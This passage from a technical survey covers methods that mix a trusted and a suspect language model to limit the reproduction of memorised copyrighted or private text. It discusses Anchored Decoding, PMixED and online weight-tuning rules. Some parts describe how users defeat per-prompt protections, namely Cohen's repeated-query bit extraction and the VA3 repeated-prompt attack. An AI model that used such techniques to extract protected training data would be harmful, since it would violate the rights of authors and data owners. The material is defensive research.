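If the limit is zero, the program uses the trusted model alone, and if the suspect model's own prediction is within the limit, it uses the suspect model alone. Otherwise it searches for the α at which the divergence equals the limit. Because the divergence rises steadily with α, there is only one such value. The program uses Newton's method, which improves each guess using the slope of the divergence. If a guess falls outside the interval known to contain the answer, the program halves the interval instead. With a limit of 1 nat in the example, the guesses are 0.5, 0.602 and 0.583, and the third is accurate to three decimal places.

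He et al. run this search after applying the temperature and any penalty on repeated words, so the limit holds for the distribution that the program samples from. If an operator altered the distribution after the search, for example by dropping unlikely tokens, the limit might no longer hold.

### Carrying unspent budget forward

The operator chooses k, the allowance per token. For answers of up to T tokens, the divergence budget for the whole answer is K = k · T. The program adds up the divergence it has used so far, and the allowance for token number t is

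k_t = max(0, t · k − nats spent so far − debt)

Suppose k is 0.5, there is no debt, and the models nearly agree on the first three tokens, each of which uses 0.1 nats. The fourth token's allowance is then 4 × 0.5 − 0.3, or 1.7 nats. If the fourth token is the choice between A, B and C, the program sets α to 0.68, and A has a probability of 0.51. With a fixed limit of 0.5 nats per token and nothing carried forward, α would be 0.48 and A's probability would be 0.22. If the program uses all 1.7 nats on the fourth token, the fifth token's allowance returns to 0.5 nats.

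Carrying budget forward lets the suspect model supply an unusual name or fact after a run of ordinary words. It also lets enough unused budget build up to allow a burst of copying. If 100 easy tokens use 0.1 nats each, the allowance for the next token is 40.5 nats. The program could then take 12 consecutive tokens from the suspect model alone, at 3.83 nats each, and the chance that all 12 were A would be 28%. An operator who worries about this could cap the amount carried forward, which would only tighten the limit.

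### Starting in debt

The debt in the formula depends on the prompt. For each token of the prompt after the first, the program computes ln(p_suspect / p_trusted), the log of how much more probable that token is under the suspect model. It sets negative values to zero and averages the five largest. A high average suggests that the suspect model has memorised text in the prompt that the trusted model hasn't.

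If the five largest values all equaled token A's log-ratio of 4.5, the answer would start 4.5 nats in debt. With k at 0.5, the trusted model would write the first nine tokens alone, and the tenth would have an allowance of 0.5 nats.

He and colleagues justify the debt with an experiment on excerpts from copyrighted novels, in which most copied passages began near the start of the continuation. This is evidence against starting with the suspect model, as the two-token schedule of Li and colleagues does. Differences in the prompts probably explain part of the conflict. Unlike most ordinary questions, a long excerpt from a novel leaves the suspect model in the middle of a memorised passage, so its next word may be a copy.

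### From single tokens to the whole answer

The per-token limits add up to a limit on the whole answer because of the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence between two models' distributions over complete answers equals the sum of their divergences at each token, averaged over the answers that the first model would write. Whatever the program has written, it never lets the running total exceed t · k after t tokens, and any debt only lowers that total. Since the total never exceeds K for any answer, the average can't exceed K, so the system meets the KL version of near access-freeness with a budget of K.

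What does a budget of K nats guarantee about a harmful event, such as reciting a particular passage? Let ε be the event's probability under the trusted model and q its probability under the mixture. If we reduce every answer to a yes or no on whether the event happened, the divergence can only fall, so

q · ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K

The terms q · ln q + (1 − q) · ln(1 − q) are never below −ln 2, and −(1 − q) · ln(1 − ε) is never negative. This leaves q · ln(1/ε) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

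q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

The bound is useful only if ln(1/ε) is much larger than K. The table applies the bound to 200-token answers with k = 0.1 and k = 1.5, which give budgets of 20 and 300 nats. It assumes that the trusted model gives each next word of a passage a probability of 0.05 and does no better than chance on the phone number.

| Event | Probability under trusted model | Bound with K = 20 | Bound with K = 300 |
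|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting a 200-token passage | 10^−260 | 3.5% | 50% |
| Ending the answer with a 50-token passage | 10^−65 | 14% | none |
| Revealing a random ten-digit phone number | 10^−10 | 90% | none |

With the smaller budget, the guarantee is useful for the long passage and nearly useless for the phone number. With the larger budget, it is weak for the long passage and meaningless for the rest, where the formula gives values above 1. He and colleagues treat a k of 1.5 as representative of the settings that strongly reduce copying, so the protection they measured there comes mostly from how the models behave in practice rather than from the theorem.

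A better proof would not help much, because a system that recited the long passage in 3% of answers and otherwise matched the trusted model exactly would diverge from it by only about 18 nats, which is within the smaller budget.

A stronger guarantee requires a stricter measure. He and colleagues also derive a version that limits the largest log-ratio at each token instead of the average. Its solution is

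p(y) = min( c · p_suspect(y), e^(k_t) · p_trusted(y) )

where the program picks c so that the probabilities sum to one. No token can then be more than e^(k_t) times as probable as under the trusted model. With a limit of 1 nat, A's probability is 0.027, against 0.35 under the KL version. For the whole answer, q is at most e^K · ε, which with a budget of 20 nats limits the phone number to 4.9% and makes the long passage practically impossible. A budget of 300 nats still leaves the phone number and the 50-token passage unprotected.

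### Tests on six pairs of models

He and colleagues paired each of three suspect models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, with each of two trusted ones, TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 share a tokenizer, so they mixed the other five pairs' predictions byte by byte. They tried eleven values of k from 0.1 to 20. The same k gives a larger total budget when mixing by byte, because each byte adds to the budget and an answer has more bytes than tokens.

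They measured copying by comparing continuations of the novel excerpts with the real text in six ways. Two measures give the share of continuations whose words overlap heavily with the original, and a third estimates how many three-word sequences the texts share. The fourth adds up all copied runs of at least six words, and the last two give the longest exact copy in words and in characters. For each measure, they calculated how much of the gap between the suspect and trusted models a method closed, then averaged the six results. They called an average of 75% or more high protection, which still allows up to a quarter of the suspect model's extra copying.

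To measure quality, GPT-4.1 mini scored the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5. It also split biographies of 183 people into separate claims and checked each claim against search results. The table gives the share of supported claims and then the fluency score for each method's best result with high protection.

| Trusted and suspect models | Trusted model alone | CP-Fuse | TokenSwap | Anchored Decoding |
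|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma, Llama 3.1 | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.20 / 3.21 | 0.44 / 3.77 | 0.53 / 4.02 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 3.1 | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.23 / 3.75 | 0.49 / 3.90 | 0.52 / 4.23 |
| TinyComma, Qwen 2.5 | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.18 / 3.26 | 0.37 / 3.80 | 0.48 / 4.27 |
| Comma 7B, Qwen 2.5 | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.25 / 3.95 | 0.42 / 3.98 | 0.49 / 4.30 |
| TinyComma, Llama 4 Scout | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.27 / 3.97 | 0.47 / 3.75 | 0.56 / 4.43 |
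| Comma 7B, Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.37 / 4.30 | below 75% | 0.56 / 4.46 |

TokenSwap takes the probabilities of about a hundred common words, such as "the" and "because", from the small model and the rest from the large one. Anchored Decoding beat TokenSwap and CP-Fuse on both measures with every pair.

The comparison somewhat favors Anchored Decoding. It is adjustable, so He and colleagues could pick the setting that just reached 75%, while CP-Fuse and TokenSwap have one setting each and may give up quality for protection beyond that level. CP-Fuse was also at a disadvantage because it is not designed for pairs with one trusted model, and He and colleagues acknowledge using it outside its assumptions.

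Methods that use the suspect model alone did worse. A system prompt telling the model not to reproduce copyrighted text hardly reduced copying, and slightly increased it with Qwen. MemFree, which blocks any token that would complete a word sequence on a list of protected text, reached 75% with one pair. A method that lowers the probability of tokens favoured by a retrieved protected passage reached 75% with four pairs. Both scored below Anchored Decoding wherever they reached 75%.

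Smaller tests on 560 newspaper articles and with a version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions gave similar results. With k at 1.5, the mixture of TinyComma and Llama 3.1 performed about as well as Llama alone on question answering, summarising and programming, each tested on 400 items.

He and colleagues sorted the biographies by how often each person appears in text and raised k step by step. Accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people and slowly for obscure ones. For the most obscure, it levelled off at a low value because Llama was unreliable about them. An operator whose users ask about specialised subjects should test those subjects separately, because an average over all biographies hides the loss.

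### Which parts of the method matter

He and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time, using TinyComma and Llama 3.1. Several changes gave a worse balance between copying and quality:

- using the suspect model whenever its divergence fits the allowance and the trusted model otherwise, with no mixing
- starting with the trusted model for a set number of tokens, then switching to the suspect model for good
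- giving every token the same limit, with nothing carried forward
- letting the suspect model write until it has spent the whole budget, then switching to the trusted model
- averaging the log-ratios over the entire prompt instead of the five largest, or removing the debt altogether

Switching from the suspect to the trusted model resembles the two-token schedule of Li and colleagues, so its poor result is further evidence against using that schedule for memorised books. The number of log-ratios in the debt made little difference. Limiting the largest log-ratio instead of the KL divergence improved fluency at a given level of copying but lowered factual accuracy. Limiting the largest log-ratio is therefore a reasonable choice for fiction, where a stronger guarantee matters more than rare facts.

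The useful range of k may be narrow. In an example that He and colleagues traced token by token, the trusted model dominated the opening at k = 0.1, and the suspect model was almost unconstrained at k = 3.

### Running cost

When the models share a tokenizer, Anchored Decoding slows generation less than CP-Fuse and TokenSwap, which took 1.3 times as long per token as Llama 3.1 70B alone. Anchored Decoding produced its first token after 196 milliseconds, compared with 181 for Llama. Computing the debt adds almost no time, because both models have to process the prompt anyway.

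Computing the debt is slow when the models are mixed byte by byte, because the program must convert token probabilities into byte probabilities at every position in the prompt. The wait for the first byte rose from 144 to 3,567 milliseconds with the debt, and to 186 without it. A chat service would probably prefer to drop the debt or build a trusted model with a matching tokenizer.

### Cohen's objection

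A limit on each prompt doesn't restrict what a user can extract over many prompts. Cohen proves this with a model that leaks its training data one bit at a time. The "safe" model flips a fair coin, and the leaky model flips a slightly biased one. If the prompt is a number, such as 500, the direction of the bias reveals the 500th bit of the training data. With k at 0.1 bits, the coin shows the correct bit 53.6% of the time, so each answer looks almost random. But a user who asks about a thousand times and takes the majority gets the bit right with 99% confidence, and can then do the same for the next bit.

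Cohen's other construction uses the minimum rule to make CP-Δ answer a description of a work's ideas with the work itself. Each model stores its half of the training works under descriptions of their ideas. When a user enters one of these descriptions, the model that holds the work gives it a probability of one and every other answer a probability of zero. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is then zero for every answer except the work, so rescaling raises the work's probability to one.

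Anchored Decoding avoids the second problem because K is the same for every prompt, although a large K protects very little. It still has the first problem, because every new prompt gets a new budget. Even the best figure in the table above, 3.5% for the long passage, doesn't limit a user who makes 29 attempts, because 29 × 3.5% is about 100%.

An attack on image models suggests that repetition matters in practice. Cohen describes VA3, by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, which sends the same short prompt many times and keeps the image closest to a target work. Repetition raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40% to 13.64% with ordinary captions, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with optimised ones. The attack was tested against a variant of CP-k, the rejection-based algorithm of Vyas and colleagues. This variant accepted a fixed share of the images instead of using a fixed threshold, so CP-k's guarantee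 does not strictly apply.

He and colleagues say that meeting the near access-freeness standard does not certify that an output is non-infringing, and that what the standard means in practice depends on whether the trusted model is free of protected text. This concedes the legal point but does not solve the problem of repeated prompts.

Cohen proposes a different standard that covers a user's whole interaction with a model. It compares the user's chance of copying a work with what that chance would be if the training data had excluded the work and everything derived from it. Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this standard if no protected work appears in more than one training item. Differential privacy means that, apart from a small probability of failure, adding or removing one item changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is now a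 privacy setting.

The resulting limit is demanding. With ε at 5 and 200,000 protected works, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying would need a risk of about 3 in a billion in the comparison case. (Cohen's own illustration says about one in a million, but the formula in the theorem gives the smaller number.)

### A budget shared across prompts

Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, had already used a divergence limit to set mixing weights, with a total budget that covers many prompts. Their method, PMixED, protects private data that a developer uses to fine-tune a public model. The public model acts as the trusted one, and it works as follows:

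1. The developer splits the private data into 80 parts and fine-tunes a separate copy of the public model on each.
2. For each new token, the program selects each copy with a probability of 3%. If it selects none, the public model writes the token.
3. For each selected copy, it finds the largest weight that keeps an arithmetic mixture of that copy and the public model within the limit.
4. It averages these mixtures and draws the token.

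The limit uses Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. At order 1 it is the KL divergence, and as the order grows it approaches the largest log-ratio. Flemings and colleagues used order 3 and required the divergence to stay within the limit in both directions. This is much stricter than a KL limit of the same size. With 0.5 nats in the three-token example, the private copy gets a weight of about 0.05 and A gets a probability of 0.057. Under Anchored Decoding, also with 0.5 nats, A's probability is 0.22.

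Because every copy stays close to the public model, removing one of the 80 parts changes the average only slightly. Flemings and colleagues divide a total privacy budget of ε = 8 among 1,024 tokens, and the guarantee covers all of them together, whatever the prompts are. An ε of 8 allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 3,000, so the formal guarantee is loose.

The PMixED paper tested the method with GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. The public model had a perplexity of 38.6, ordinary fine-tuning without privacy lowered it to 25.1, and PMixED reached 32.0. That was about one point better than DP-SGD, the standard method, which adds noise during training. Spreading the same privacy budget over 8,192 tokens raised perplexity by 1.6 points.

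An operator with a single suspect model can't get the same benefit, because PMixED hides each part's influence among 80 copies. With one copy, the limit would fall below 0.008 nats per token, and the suspect model's weight in the three-token example would be under 1%. The service must also stop, or fall back on the public model, once it has used up its tokens. Flemings and colleagues describe this as perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

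The follow-up paper *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that PMixED deducts too much from the privacy budget for easy tokens. Sometimes the private and public models are so similar that the private copies get full weight while diverging far less than the limit allows, but PMixED still deducts the token's full share. The paper instead calculates the actual privacy loss by comparing the output with and without each copy. Anchored Decoding similarly deducts only the divergence it has used. With private data, the amount deducted depends on that data, and Flemings and colleagues warn that even checking whether the total has passed its limit can leak further information.

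## Update the weight when each model can be scored separately

Tuning α from feedback is easiest when the operator can score both models after every round. Suppose an email assistant suggests text and the user edits it before sending. The program can then compute the probability each model assigns to the sent email. Or both models could draft an answer to the same question, and a checker could grade both.

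Online-learning researchers call feedback that scores each model separately full information. With bandit feedback, the program learns only the score of what it chose. Nikolaou and Terzi (2026), in *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback*, describe this case as considerably harder in the selection problem they study.

The guarantees below are theorems about scores. The accompanying experiments measured prediction or accuracy, not harm from a suspect model.

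### The update for two models

Exponential weights is exponentiated gradient with each model's own loss as its slope, so it multiplies each weight by exp(−η · loss), where η is the step size. After every round, the ratio of the two weights becomes

α_new / (1 − α_new) = α / (1 − α) · exp(η · (ℓ_trusted − ℓ_suspect))

where ℓ_suspect and ℓ_trusted are the two models' losses in that round. Taking logarithms gives the update for the log-odds θ:

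θ_new = θ + η · (ℓ_trusted − ℓ_suspect)

Suppose α starts at 0.4, the step size is 0.5, and the suspect model's loss is 0.1 lower than the trusted model's in every round. The log-odds of α start at −0.41 and rise by 0.05 per round.

| Rounds | Log-odds | Suspect weight α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.524 |
| 50 | 2.09 | 0.890 |
| 100 | 4.59 | 0.990 |
| 200 | 9.59 | 0.9999 |

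Only the total advantage matters, so the same 100 scores in any other order would also end at 0.99.

Real scores are noisier. Suppose a judge compares two drafts and gives the worse one a loss of 1 and the better one a loss of 0. If the suspect model wins 55% of the time, its average advantage is still 0.1, but there is a 13% chance that α is below its starting value after 100 rounds. If the two models are equally good, α still ends above 0.9 in 31% of 100-round runs by luck alone. A step size of 0.05 practically rules that out, but a steady advantage of 0.1 then raises α only to 0.52 in 100 rounds.

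### What the regret bound guarantees

The usual guarantee limits regret, which is the rule's total loss minus that of the better model in hindsight. Here the rule's loss in a round is the weighted average of the two models' losses. The proof follows the sum of the weights, W, without renormalising:

1. W starts at 1. After T rounds, it is at least w · exp(−η · L), where w is the better model's starting weight and L is its total loss.
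2. If losses lie between 0 and 1, each round multiplies W by at most exp(−η · average loss + η²/8). This is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities.
3. Multiplying over all rounds and comparing the result with step 1 gives

regret ≤ ln(1/w) / η + η · T / 8

In the 100-round example, w is 0.4 and the bound is 8.1. The actual regret is about 1.8, compared with 6.0 if α had stayed at 0.4 throughout.

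With equal starting weights and the best step size for a known number of rounds T, the bound becomes √(T · ln 2 / 2). It is 5.9 for 100 rounds and 59 for 10,000, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.059 to 0.006. The bound holds for any sequence of scores, even one that an adversary chose.

A weighted average of the two models' grades is the expected grade of a program that picks one model at random for each answer, according to the weights. A geometric mixture's answers may score below that average, as in the coding test by Shi and colleagues, and grading each model's drafts separately would not reveal this.

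### Log loss and Bayes' rule

When the score is how well each model predicts some text, the natural loss is log loss, −ln p(y), where y is the token that actually came next. With a step size of one, exp(−loss) is just p(y), so the update is

α_new = α · p_suspect(y) / (α · p_suspect(y) + (1 − α) · p_trusted(y))

This update is Bayes' rule, with α as the probability that the suspect model is the source of the text. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses the same equivalence for a mixture of infinitely many simple classifiers. In the three-token example, seeing A raises α from 0.5 to 0.989, while seeing B instead lowers it to 0.119.

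If the program predicts with an arithmetic mixture under these weights, the denominator above is the probability it gave to y. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole text cancels all the intermediate terms and leaves

P_mixture = α₁ · P_suspect + (1 − α₁) · P_trusted

where α₁ is the starting weight and each P is the probability of the complete text. With equal starting weights, P_mixture is at least half the larger of the two probabilities, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds the better model's by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the text. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, give this argument for any starting weights, and the excess is then at most −ln w. An operator could therefore start the suspect model at 0.1, and if it proved better, the total cost of that caution would be no more than 2.3 nats.

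The ln 2 limit does not hold for the geometric mixture. If the first token is A, the equal-weight geometric mixture gives it probability 0.236 and falls 1.34 nats behind the suspect model, while the arithmetic mixture falls 0.68 nats behind.

The formula for P_mixture also shows why the program must not apply this update to text that the mixture is writing. After each copied token, the suspect model would look like the better predictor and gain weight. This would turn the token-by-token mixture into the whole-answer one, which is far more likely to copy a long passage. CP-Fuse, from Abad and colleagues, instead moves weight away from the model that has better predicted the text so far. Updates should wait until the answer is finished and use text from elsewhere, such as the user's edited email.

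Bayesian weights also limit how much mixing can help, because P_mixture for a whole text can never exceed the larger of the two models' probabilities for it. Suppose the suspect model gives the first token 0.9 and the trusted model gives it 0.1, and the two probabilities swap at each token after that. Each model alone has an average loss of 1.20 nats per token. The Bayesian mixture has the same loss, because α rises to 0.9 each time just before the trusted model does better. A fixed weight of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. To find the best fixed weight, the operator can use exponentiated gradient on the mixture's log loss, as D'Angelo and Flammarion do. Their update credits each component with its share of the mixture's probability for each observed token.

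### Recovering when conditions change

Exponential weights responds slowly to a change after a long run of similar results. Suppose the suspect model is better than the trusted one by 0.1 per round until a faulty update from its supplier makes it worse by 0.1. After 100 good rounds, α takes another 92 rounds to fall below 0.5. After 1,000 good rounds, it takes another 992. By then, a program that stores α in double precision may also have rounded it to exactly 1, in which case it can never fall.

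Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced the fixed-share rule for sequences in which different models are best at different times. After each exponential-weights update, every model gives a small fraction σ of its weight to the others. For two models,

α_new = σ + (1 − 2σ) · α_updated

so α always stays between σ and 1 − σ. The table repeats the example with three values of σ.

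| Share σ | α after 100 good rounds | Rounds to fall below 0.5 | α after 1,000 good rounds | Rounds to fall below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 92 | 1.000 | 992 |
| 0.001 | 0.971 | 61 | 0.980 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 0.831 | 24 | 0.834 | 25 |

With sharing, the recovery time hardly depends on how long the good run lasted. The drawback is that the weaker model keeps more influence while conditions are stable. This partly helps here, because the trusted model keeps some of its veto. But the suspect model also keeps a weight of at least σ, so the rule can't remove it completely.

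Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, give the bound for log loss. With two models, T rounds and one change, the excess over the best sequence of models is at most

ln 2 + ln(1/σ) + (T − 2) · ln(1/(1 − σ))

Suppose the suspect model is better by 0.1 nats per round for 500 rounds, then worse by 0.1 nats per round for another 500. Either model alone finishes 50 nats behind a program that switches at the right moment. Plain Bayesian updating can't beat the better single model, so it finishes at least 50 nats behind. Fixed share with σ at 0.001 finishes at most 8.6 nats behind. With σ at 0.01, the limit rises to 15.3 nats, because the last term of the bound grows with every round without a switch.

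Koolen and de Rooij consider this a serious drawback, since the operator has to choose σ in advance and a poor choice adds to the loss in every round. One solution is to lower σ over time. With two models and σ set to 1/(2t) in round t, Adamskiy and colleagues' results imply that the mixture's loss over any stretch of rounds ending at round t exceeds the better model's by at most ln(2t), which is 7.6 nats at round 1,000. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on fixed share in the worst case if σ may vary. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) uses a learned controller, a transformer in one version, to adjust the update after each loss.

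The guarantee is looser for scores between 0 and 1. According to *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019), the regret of fixed share with N models and step size η is at most 2 · ln(Nτ)/η + η · τ on any stretch of up to τ rounds. With two models and the best step size, this bound is about 0.09 per round over 10,000 rounds, but 0.65 per round over 100 rounds, which is too loose to be useful.

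### From n-grams to perplexity

Language modelling used these weights long before large neural networks. An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. In *Beyond Word N-Grams*, Pereira, Singer and Tishby (1996) instead combined predictions from contexts of many lengths. Each context has a weight that sets how much of the prediction comes from that context and how much from longer ones. After every word, they add the difference between the two log-probabilities of that word to the weight's log-odds. This is the update above with a step size of one. They store the log-odds because the likelihoods shrink exponentially and cause numerical errors. Their mixture predicted text better than the single most probable model in it.

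Mavromatis, Karypis and Karypis (2024), in *Pack of LLMs*, apply a similar idea to large language models, using the user's prompt as the text to predict. They measure each model's perplexity, the exponential of its average log loss per token. For two models, their simpler method, PackLLM-sim, sets

θ = (ln PPL_trusted − ln PPL_suspect) / τ

where τ is now a temperature, usually 0.1 or 1. The program then averages the logits with these weights, giving a geometric mixture. If the suspect model has a perplexity of 10 on the prompt and the trusted model has 15, α is 0.60 with τ at 1 and 0.98 with τ at 0.1. This is exponential weights from an equal start, with a step size of 1/(τ · number of prompt tokens). Bayesian updating over a 100-token prompt would raise α almost to 1.

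A second version, PackLLM-opt, searches for the weights that give the mixture itself the lowest perplexity on the prompt. Mavromatis and colleagues tested more than 100 models and reported average gains of 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points over other test-time methods on 25 tasks.

The method assumes that a model that predicts the prompt well will also answer it well. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) supports this by observing that a model's perplexity on the input follows the same trend as its perplexity on the answer. It uses this connection to update a model's parameters, not to choose between models.

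Perplexity per token is also a biased comparison when tokenizers differ. *Cool-Fusion* (2024), which uses perplexity to select among text segments from several models, points out that perplexity favours longer segments and the tokenizers that produce them. If two models each have a total log loss of 250 nats on a text, but one tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses are 2.5 and 2.0 nats per token. With τ at 0.1, the second model would get 99.3% of the weight, even though both models gave the text the same probability. Dividing both totals by the number of bytes in the text removes this error.

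### When the better score comes from memorising

The regret bound limits only the loss that the operator scores, so regret can be low even when the mixture is harmful. If the suspect model scores better, low regret requires giving it most of the weight. In the 100-round example, its weight α rises from 0.4 to 0.99. If the program uses these weights in a geometric mixture, the probability of the harmful token A rises from 0.14 to 0.89, almost the same as under the suspect model alone.

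Scoring models by how well they predict text is especially risky because memorised text is the easiest to predict. Abad and colleagues found that their deliberately overfitted models had perplexities close to 1 on the texts they had memorised. They also suspect that CP-Δ had a slightly lower perplexity than CP-Fuse because CP-Δ reproduced memorised passages. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) uses low perplexity as a sign that a prompt occurred in some form in the training data. Mavromatis and colleagues also describe perplexity as a measure of how an input relates to a model's training data, and they consider this an advantage.

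Suppose a user pastes in an excerpt from a novel, and the suspect model gives each word a probability of 0.9 while the trusted model gives it 0.05. The perplexities are 1.1 and 20, so the simple PackLLM formula sets α to 0.95 with τ at 1 and to almost 1 with τ at 0.1. Anchored Decoding instead uses the same log-ratios to restrict the suspect model, starting the answer with a debt of 2.9 nats. Perplexity alone doesn't show whether the suspect model has memorised the page or is just familiar with the subject.

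Scoring the models only on text written after their training ended, such as users' new emails, removes most of the reward for memorising. But these scores don't measure harm, so the suspect model could get a high weight by predicting new emails well and then output a memorised novel for the next user.

The regret bound covers harm only if the loss includes it. In the 100-round example, an operator could add 10 to a model's loss whenever its draft copies a protected passage. One detected copy from the suspect model would lower the log-odds by 5 and cancel the gain from 100 ordinary rounds. But if the suspect model copies in 2% of its drafts, there is a 13% chance that 100 rounds contain no copy, in which case α would still reach 0.99. The penalty also loosens the regret bound, because the bound's second term grows with the square of the range of losses. For rare harms, an operator will learn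 more from a separate test with prompts chosen to provoke them.

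## Update the weight when only the combined answer is rated

Users normally rate a single answer that both models helped to write. A four-star rating doesn't show which model's contribution the user liked, and nobody sees the answer that another value of α would have produced. Exponential weights can't use such a rating because the rule needs a separate loss for each model.

Past ratings help little in judging a weight the program hasn't tried. In principle, the program can compute how probable each old answer would have been at a different α and count its rating more or less accordingly. Suppose it has 10,000 ratings of answers written at α = 0.4, and each answer contains ten choices like the one between A, B and C in the earlier example. For judging α = 0.5, those ratings are about as informative as 4,300 new ones. With 100 such choices per answer, they are about as informative as two,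 because a handful of ratings make up nearly all of the estimate. The program therefore has to learn from new answers.

### Try a few preset weights

The simplest method picks one of a few preset weights at random for each answer and gradually favours the presets with better ratings. EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandit feedback, does this by keeping a probability for each option. Mendonça, Rei and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning Meets Machine Translation Evaluation*, used it to choose between translation systems. Applied to preset weights, it works as follows:

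1. The program picks preset j with probability p_j and writes the whole answer with it.
2. It converts the user's rating into a loss between 0 and 1 and divides the loss by p_j.
3. It multiplies p_j by exp(−η · loss / p_j), leaves the other presets alone, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

The division corrects for how rarely the program tries some presets. If it uses a preset for a tenth of all answers, each rating of that preset counts ten times as much. Each preset's estimated loss then equals its true loss on average.

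Suppose the presets are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and η is 0.1. The program picks 0.6 and the user rates the answer 0.8 out of 1, which gives a loss of 0.2.

| Preset α | Probability before | Loss divided by probability | Multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0 | 1 | 0.204 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.510 |
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.667 | 0.936 | 0.286 |

The preset became less likely despite its good rating because any loss above zero lowers the probability of the preset that the program used. A rating of 0.2 would have lowered it further, to 0.247. Over many answers, the preset with the smallest average loss becomes the most likely.

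Seeing only one result per round slows learning. With three presets and the best step size, the bound on expected regret is 81 over 1,000 answers, compared with 23 if the user rated an answer from every preset in every round. The bound grows with the number of presets, so three or four are better than twenty.

Mendonça and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback by replaying human ratings from a 2019 translation contest. For English to German, with 22 systems and 1,997 sentences, exponential weights could use the ratings of all the systems at once. Its final top three included two or three of the contest's official top three, depending on how it filled in missing ratings, while EXP3's included only one. For German to Czech, with 11 systems, EXP3's top three included two or three. Both methods selected whole systems instead of mixing predictions, but choosing among preset weights is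 the same kind of problem.

### Estimate the slope from the sampled tokens

The program can also estimate which way to move α without switching between presets. Because it draws tokens at random, it can check whether better-rated answers contain tokens that a higher α would have made more likely. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) used this principle in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* to train a translation model from a single score per translation. They calculated the gradient by multiplying the score by the slope of the output's log-probability.

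For a geometric mixture, that slope has a simple form. Let r(y) be the log-ratio ln(p_suspect(y) / p_trusted(y)). Then

slope of ln p(y) with respect to α = r(y) − r̄

where r̄ is the average of r over the mixture's next-token distribution. In the three-token example with α at 0.5, r̄ is −0.69. The slope is 5.19 for A, −1.31 for B and −2.31 for C, so raising α makes A more likely and the others less likely.

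The update for the log-odds of the weight is

θ_new = θ + η · (rating − average rating) · α(1 − α) · Σ (r(y) − r̄)

where the sum runs over the tokens in the answer. Suppose α is 0.5, η is 0.5, the average rating so far is 0.7, and an answer containing B gets 0.9. If the models agree on every other token, only B contributes to the sum. The log-odds change by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × (−1.31), or −0.033, and α falls to 0.492. If the answer had contained A and received the same rating, α would have risen to 0.532. So if A were the next word of a memorised novel and the user enjoyed it, the update would give the suspect model more control.

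Subtracting the average rating doesn't change the expected update, because the slopes average to zero over the tokens the program might draw, but it does reduce noise. Without the subtraction, the rating of 0.9 for B would have moved the log-odds by −0.148, more than four times as far, because most ratings are positive. Kreutzer and colleagues call such corrections control variates and found that they sped up learning and improved generalisation. They also derive an update for cases where people only choose the better of two translations.

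They improved a French-to-English model by up to 5.89 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. They used simulated feedback to update the parameters of a model that ordinary training had already made competent. Tuning a single mixing weight is a smaller problem, but the slope estimate is very noisy for a long answer because one rating applies to every token.

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, and raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 would improve the average by 0.02. If each answer contains 100 choices like the one between A, B and C, the program needs about 3,400 ratings before the slope's standard error is as small as the slope. Comparing presets of 0.4 and 0.6 directly reaches the same precision with about 400 ratings, however long the answers are. Presets are therefore better for tuning a single α in a chat service. The slope estimate is more useful when answers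 are very short, or when the weight depends on the text and there are too many possible settings to try one by one. The slope estimate fails under greedy decoding because there is no random variation to learn from.

### Train a controller

A controller is a small network that reads the prompt and the answer so far and sets the weights for the next few tokens. During training, it tries different weights, and reinforcement learning makes those that led to better-than-expected answers more likely. In *RLAE*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a controller with about 400 million parameters. It sets the weights of an arithmetic mixture, and in the main tests it updates them every four tokens.

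During training, the controller receives a reward only at the end of an answer, based on a benchmark measure such as accuracy. One version uses a single agent to set all the weights. In the other, each model has its own agent, which outputs a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming (MBPP).

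| Models | Test | Best single model | One agent | One agent per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2 7B | MMLU | 66.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2 7B | GSM8K | 85.7 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| The same two and Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 68.2 | 69.2 | 70.1 |
| The same two and Qwen 2.5 7B | GPQA | 36.4 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| The same two and Qwen 2.5 7B | MBPP | 76.3 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
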